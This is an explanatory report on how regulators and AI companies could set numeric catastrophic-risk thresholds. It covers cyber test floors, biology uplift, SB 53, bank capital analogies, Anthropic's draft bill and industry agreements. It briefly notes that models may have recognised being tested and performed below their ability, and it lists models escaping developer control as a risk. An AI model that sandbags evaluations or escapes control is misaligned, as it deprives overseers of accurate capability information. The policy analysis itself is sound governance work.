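California's law sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, but regulators in other fields do. In *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of government guidance with Anthropic's original safety policy, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) surveyed the limits for events that kill at least 1,000 people. The recommended maximum yearly chance of such an event ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion.

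Multiplying the chance by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths a year. For an event that kills exactly 1,000 people:

1,000 × 1 in 10,000 = 0.1 deaths a year

1,000 × 1 in 10 billion = 0.0000001 deaths a year

The strictest limit allows a millionth of the harm the loosest allows. The next table shows some of the limits that Koessler and colleagues collected, with expected deaths given as the average time between deaths.

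| Limit for an event with 1,000 deaths | Yearly chance | On average, one death every |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 | 10 years |
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 years |
| Netherlands, nuclear power | 1 in 1 billion | 1 million years |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: unacceptable | 1 in 1 billion | 1 million years |
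| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: acceptable | 1 in 100 billion | 100 million years |

The British limits are 100,000 times looser than the Swiss ones for the same number of deaths. Better accident data would not close this gap, because the gap reflects different views of how much risk the public should accept.

The Dutch limit also reflects a particular aversion to large disasters. It allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, and each tenfold rise in deaths makes the permitted chance 100 times smaller. A simple limit on expected deaths would make it only ten times smaller. People who think AI could cause exceptionally large disasters have a reason to prefer a rule like the Dutch one, but that preference is also a value judgement.

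IAPS tentatively suggested that Anthropic use the upper limits for the more dangerous of two safety levels and limits about 100 times stricter for the other. It thought the company's thresholds at the time probably allowed more risk than these limits would. It also argued that a government or industry body should eventually standardise such thresholds, and that they should limit the absolute increase in risk. A rule that let a model raise a risk by 10%, for example, would allow a large absolute increase wherever the risk was already high.

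### Five companies, each within its limit

Even a company that chose a defensible limit and kept to it could not control the total. Suppose five companies each release models that add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths, and that the five risks are independent. The chance of at least one such event in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

That is five times the limit each company accepted. Expected deaths rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, and over ten years the chance of at least one event is about 1 in 200. If the limit applied to each model instead of each company, the total risk would be about 1 in 120 a year with the 81 models that Kumar and Manning forecast above 10²⁶ FLOPs by the end of 2028.

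The companies' risks may overlap. If the same few criminals would carry out the same attack with whichever model they could get, five models might add little more risk than one. But limiting each model's marginal risk doesn't control the total risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that, depending on the baseline, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

American regulators dealt with a simpler version of this problem for rocket launches. They used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old sum of 90. A launch company can manage that total because it controls all three hazards, whereas no AI company controls what the other four release.

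If five AI companies had to keep their total risk below 1 in 10,000 and split it equally, each would have to stay below about 1 in 50,000. If a sixth entered the market, each share would fall to 1 in 60,000. Somebody would have to decide whether the newcomer gets an equal share, and whether a company with more users should get a larger one. Each company would want the others to give up more. An authority over all of them could divide the total, even if it knew less than any of them about how their models work.

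A national regulator could cap the total risk only from the companies it can regulate. If five countries each allowed their own companies a total risk of 1 in 10,000, the worldwide risk would be about 1 in 2,000. The 27 nations that agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds would therefore have to agree on a combined total as well as a limit for each company.

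## How can regulators and companies share the decision?

A regulator can make some of the five decisions behind a threshold, from what to measure to what happens when a model crosses it, and leave the rest to companies. Anterola and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for this, a common floor.

### A common floor for cyberattacks

Their cyber test is the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Each model gets a fixed number of attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. If a model completes the whole attack even once, it reaches the floor and its developer must add safeguards. The table shows how some models had done by mid-2026.

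| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a budget of 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues set the floor at the first complete attack because no model before 2026 had managed one. It is also much harder for companies to dispute whether a model finished the attack than whether a success rate such as 5% is the right threshold.

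This means that the floor doesn't depend on their formula for expected harm (attempts × success rate × harm per success). They use the formula to estimate how far a company would have to restrict access to a model that has crossed the floor. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. On their assumptions, a public release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the company would have to cut criminals' effective access to:

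$1 billion ÷ $68 billion ≈ 1.5% of what a public release gives them

The 1.5% figure is fragile because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, including how much each kind of release exposes the public. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders, but about 73% of the added harm comes from simple crimes such as phishing, where defenders probably already have good AI tools.

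Their broader conclusion, that a public release would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, is more robust. If defenders cancelled out all the simple crimes, about $18 billion of added harm would remain. If cybercrime cost the world only $100 billion a year, the low end of the estimate they use, the added harm would still be about $14 billion. But the $1 billion limit comes from California's law, where it describes the damage from a single incident, and nobody with authority has decided that it is the right limit for a year's worth of small crimes.

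### Why the test needs fixed rules

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Zero successes in 10 are consistent with a rate as high as 31%. A company could therefore run the test honestly, see no successes and release a model that completes the attack once in ten tries on average.

The number of attempts determines how often this happens. The table gives the chance that a model completes at least one attack and so reaches the floor.

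| True success rate | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |

A company could stay under the floor by running fewer attempts, so Anterola and colleagues want the number of attempts fixed in advance. To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, they would also apply the floor only if the bottom of the statistical range is above zero. This condition has no effect, because with the method they name, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a single success always puts the bottom of the range above zero. For 1 success in 10 attempts, it is 0.25%.

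The omission does little damage. A model that can't carry out a 32-step attack is very unlikely to finish one by luck, so a single success is good evidence that the model is capable. Missing a capable model is the more serious error, and running more attempts makes it less likely.

Every company also has to test with the same token budget. Models did up to 59% better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and their performance showed no sign of levelling off. A company that tested with the smaller budget might see no successes from a model that would have several with the larger one. A well-funded criminal group could also get more out of a model than the official test did by spending more on tokens. The software that connects the model to its hacking tools has to be the same for everyone too, since better tools raise the score.

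### What the floor would have changed

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed three times as many attacks, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy has no cyber threshold. Under the proposed floor, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic can restrict a model without a threshold, and has done so, but a common floor would have let outsiders check whether it was required to.

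This floor was low by December 2026 because the developers of the strongest models had moved well past a simulated corporate network. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose higher floors. One is for models that find unknown software flaws on their own, and the highest is for models that break into well-defended systems without help. Automated systems had already found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and OpenAI's account of how Astra attacked a browser and an operating system suggests that Astra would be at or near the highest floor. Somebody would have to keep adding levels, each with a test that the best models couldn't already pass.

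Independent auditors would judge the results, but the scheme doesn't settle who may adopt or change the floor, or who punishes a company that ignores it.

Auditors could run the simulated attack today. Checking how well a company restricts access is harder, because they would need its records of how often people get through with false identities, steal accounts or trick the model into helping. No authority can demand those records to enforce a shared minimum. California can penalise developers only for breaking their own safety frameworks. Anterola and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice, or a successor to California's law, could eventually grant that power.

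### Why biology has no floor

Researchers can check their cyber estimates against crime reports, insurance claims and simulated networks. They have almost nothing to check their biological weapons estimates against, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt one, how often they succeed, or how many people a successful attack would kill.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so help with an easy stage adds little. In a made-up example, planning succeeds half the time and producing the weapon succeeds 1% of the time, so 0.5% of attempts get through both. An AI model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this to 1%, while one that raised the success rate of production to 5% would raise it to 2.5%.

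Existing tests mostly measure the wrong stages. Models already score close to the maximum on planning questions, so these tests can't distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Few tests cover the physical work.

In the closest thing to a full test, Anthropic compared experts' work with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. A later model helped slightly less. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margin of error, so the differences may be due to chance. The models may also have recognised they were being tested and done worse than they could.

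The proposal therefore only describes what a floor for biology should look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at the hardest stages, and a computer would run thousands of simulations with those estimates to account for their uncertainty. The floor would apply if the model more than doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulations. Nobody has yet gathered the estimates, so for now a regulator that wants a biological threshold has to write it in words or leave it to the companies.

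### A floor made from the companies' own thresholds

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues build the floor from what the three leading companies already accept. If Anthropic's doubled rate of progress lasts a year, and the "several months" of OpenAI's fivefold rate means three, both add the same amount of progress:

Anthropic: 12 months × (2 − 1) = 12 extra months

OpenAI: 3 months × (5 − 1) = 12 extra months

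They choose the fivefold version as the common floor because it takes more capable AI to reach, so a company that has crossed it should already count as having crossed its own threshold. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating" progress, is also compatible with it. Outsiders could measure progress from public benchmark scores, without needing a company's private records.

But a floor that every company already accepts can't be stricter than the loosest company threshold. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, but a doubled rate of progress would be far below the proposed floor. The floor would have some value because it would stop a company from loosening its threshold further. But it would not have made any of the three companies do more than it had already promised.

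### California: companies write the rules and the state checks them

California's SB 53 leaves far more to companies, including the capability thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why this might suit a technology that changes quickly. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by having companies publish evidence that lawmakers can use to write better laws later.

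How well this works depends on details the statute leaves open. The Carnegie researchers' list of open questions includes which companies the law should cover, how much detail a safety framework needs, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

The level of detail matters most for thresholds. Suppose one company writes that it "regularly tests for dangerous cyber abilities", and another promises that before each release it will run 50 attempts at a named simulated attack with a budget of 100 million tokens. If the state had the test records, it could check the second promise in an afternoon, but it could hardly ever prove that a company had broken the first. If California required more detail, thresholds would be easier to check without the state setting them, though a company could still choose a loose one.

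The Carnegie researchers don't think SB 53 is enough. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives reports of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The state needs the same few specialists that companies want to hire, and those who verify a company's claims may later work for it. For example, since working on the report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

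California then created a role for outside auditors by enacting two AI auditing bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, in the legislative session that ended in 2026. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to set up a state-recognised auditing system that includes independent verification organisations.

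Such laws can shift the job of judging compliance from the company to auditors. The effect on safety depends on the standard the auditors apply. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework would approve a company that follows a weak one. If the state set a minimum threshold for all companies, the same auditor could enforce it, so an audit law and a shared threshold are more useful together than either is alone.

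### What happened when banks used their own models

Bank regulators have shared a numeric decision with banks for more than twenty years. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, sets the international minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted by its risk.

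In 2004 the Committee allowed banks to calculate many of these weights with their own models, if their national regulator approved. The argument was the usual one for delegation, that a bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does. A crude standard rule also encourages banks to make the riskiest loans within each category, because it requires the same capital for safe and risky loans.

The results were disappointing. In 2013 the Committee published a comparison of how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky those borrowers were. For the banks furthest from the average, this difference alone could move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as 2 percentage points.

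Research on German loans suggests that some differences like these were dishonest. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that banks systematically underreported risk when they used their own models, and that banks with more to gain underreported more. Loans rated by the banks' models defaulted more often than the ratings implied. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the risk they weren't reporting.

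In 2017 the Committee kept the models but added a floor. A bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard calculation gives. Suppose the standard calculation gives $100 billion:

| Bank's own model says | Amount that counts | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $90 billion | $7.2 billion |
| $80 billion | $80 billion | $6.4 billion |
| $60 billion | $72.5 billion | $5.8 billion |
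| $40 billion | $72.5 billion | $5.8 billion |

A bank can still gain from a good model, but once it reaches the floor, it gains nothing by understating its risks further. The Committee also stopped banks from using their most flexible models for some loans, such as those to very large companies, because defaults were too rare for reliable estimates.

Bank rules divide the five decisions between regulators and banks. Regulators choose what to measure, set the 8% and the floor, and approve the models. Banks produce the risk estimates. If a bank falls short, its regulator can limit the dividends it pays.

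The case for copying this in AI is that it kept the banks' knowledge in use and limited the damage from their bias. But AI lacks two things that banking has. Banks have a standard calculation, so the regulator can say what 72.5% is a percentage of, and AI has nothing comparable outside the proposed cyber test. Loans also default every year, so researchers could compare the banks' forecasts with what happened, while an AI company might underestimate the risk of a biological attack for decades without any event showing the error.

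The bank rules also took a long time to correct. Thirteen years passed between the decision to allow the models and the agreement on a floor. The Committee then planned to phase in the floor, and later postponed the end of the phase-in to 2028. AI companies have replaced several generations of AI models in less than thirteen years.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped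 its developer's control.

Congress would choose the measure and the number by passing the bill. Independent evaluators would test the models, and a company could choose and pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If the evaluators found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The 72 hours would start when they finished the assessment, not when the danger first appeared (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

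Both figures match California's, but California uses them to define the catastrophes a developer has to plan for, so lowering them would give companies more to do. Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act, so they restrict the regulator rather than the company. Suppose officials learned that a new model would soon help criminals do $300 million of damage. California's definition would not require the developer to plan for that, and the draft would not let Commerce ask a court to block the model.

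The draft also has no number for probability. If a model had a 5% chance of contributing to an attack that killed 60 people within a year, a court would have to decide whether that risk was "imminent".

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares Anthropic's bill mainly with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects evaluators under Anthropic's bill to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

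The court procedure is also demanding. The judge would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also override state laws on frontier models, including California's, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

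Hashim concludes that Anthropic's commercial interests outweighed its concern for safety. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and that the thresholds came straight from California law. He accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them and promised to revise the wording on state laws.

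The fear of abuse is reasonable, since a government could use a blocking power to punish a company it disliked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, takes that danger seriously but would have the government block a dangerous model first and let the company challenge the order quickly in court. The challenge would protect the company against abuse, though a mistaken order could still block its model for a few days or weeks. Under Anthropic's draft, if the model was dangerous, the public would be exposed to it while the court considered the case.

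The charge that the draft serves Anthropic is partly right, but the draft would protect Anthropic and its rivals equally from the government, so it would give Anthropic no advantage over them. Hashim also considers its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic has asked for a lower compute threshold, which would cover more of its own models, but it was far more protective of its freedom over who could stop a release. The economists' models would predict this, since a reporting duty costs a company far less than a blocked model does.

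### The White House commitment

The federal government has so far preferred company pledges to legislation. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

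The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent board committee review reports on their internal controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions no means of enforcement. It also mentions no shared threshold, so each company would still choose its own numbers and tests.

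Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers and would be the natural agency to pursue one that breaks a public promise.

Outside audits and board review would help if they happened, because they would let people other than the executives see the evidence. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the agreement as a largely positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start.

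Some companies had already failed to keep the more specific promises on thresholds they made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Another voluntary promise without a numeric threshold or a penalty is unlikely to change those companies' behaviour.

### Agreements between companies

Companies could also agree on thresholds among themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, has suggested common limits on pretraining loss. Companies know the technology, and an agreement would remove each company's fear that its rivals are about to loosen their rules, but such an agreement may be illegal.

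American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, which could include agreeing to delay products or slow development. Good intentions are a weak defence. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that competitors can't decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public and that only Congress could make such an exception.

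When companies set a standard together, they can also agree not to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The three had coordinated the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid so that none of them would compete by cleaning its exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could do the same if they agreed that blocking 90% of dangerous requests was enough and none of them then tried to block 95%.

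The legal risk of an agreement therefore depends on its terms. If companies agree on a minimum safety standard and remain free to exceed it, they can still compete on safety. If they agree that nobody will release a new model before March, they restrict what customers can buy, and the risk is higher. An agreement could also become a cover for discussing prices and release dates.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to mediate safety talks between competitors or give narrow permission for them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that the EU's rules on models with systemic risk already require much of what Amodei wants.

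When a law sets the duty, companies don't have to agree on it among themselves. American law also generally lets competitors lobby the government together for a rule, so they could propose a minimum standard, argue for it in public, and let a regulator adopt it. This takes longer than a private agreement, but a regulator who answers to the public decides the number, and the rule can bind companies that would never have signed a private agreement.

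Companies that don't want to wait can each publish a threshold and follow a rival's stricter one without any agreement, as Anthropic has promised to do in some cases. They can give their test results to an independent body that tells the other companies only whether each one is above or below the threshold. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Anterola and colleagues' cyber test would suit any of these approaches, since an outside tester can run it and a company learns nothing about its rivals' products from the result.

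### How the designs compare

The table rates each design as it stands or as its supporters propose it. "Information" means how well the design uses what companies know, "competition" means how well it prevents a race to the bottom, and "legitimacy" means whether the people who choose the threshold answer to the public. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and several would change if a legislature added one missing part to the design.

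| Design | Information | Gaming | Competition | Legitimacy | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common floor (Anterola and colleagues) | Fair: workable for cyberattacks, not yet for biology | Good, if the rules fix attempts and budget | Good, if it covers every rival | Depends on who adopts it | Fair: needs new tests as models improve |
| California's SB 53 with auditors | Good: companies design their own measures | Poor: a weak threshold is legal | Poor: no minimum | Fair: elected lawmakers, but companies set the limits | Good for company frameworks, slow for the law |
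| Bank-style models with a floor | Good: companies' estimates count above the floor | Fair: the floor limits understated risk | Good: same floor for all | Good: regulators set the floor | Poor: 13 years to agree on one |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Fair: evaluators see inside companies, but the court need not defer to them | Poor: companies choose evaluators who certify themselves | Poor: no minimum threshold for companies | Fair: Congress chooses, but states lose power | Poor: needs a new act of Congress |
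| White House commitment | Good: companies keep control | Poor: no number or penalty | Poor: nothing stops a company leaving | Poor: no legislature voted on it | Good: companies can change it at any time |
| Agreement between companies | Good: companies choose together | Fair, if an outsider does the testing | Good among members, none outside | Poor: companies decide for the public | Fair: fast, unless antitrust law blocks it |
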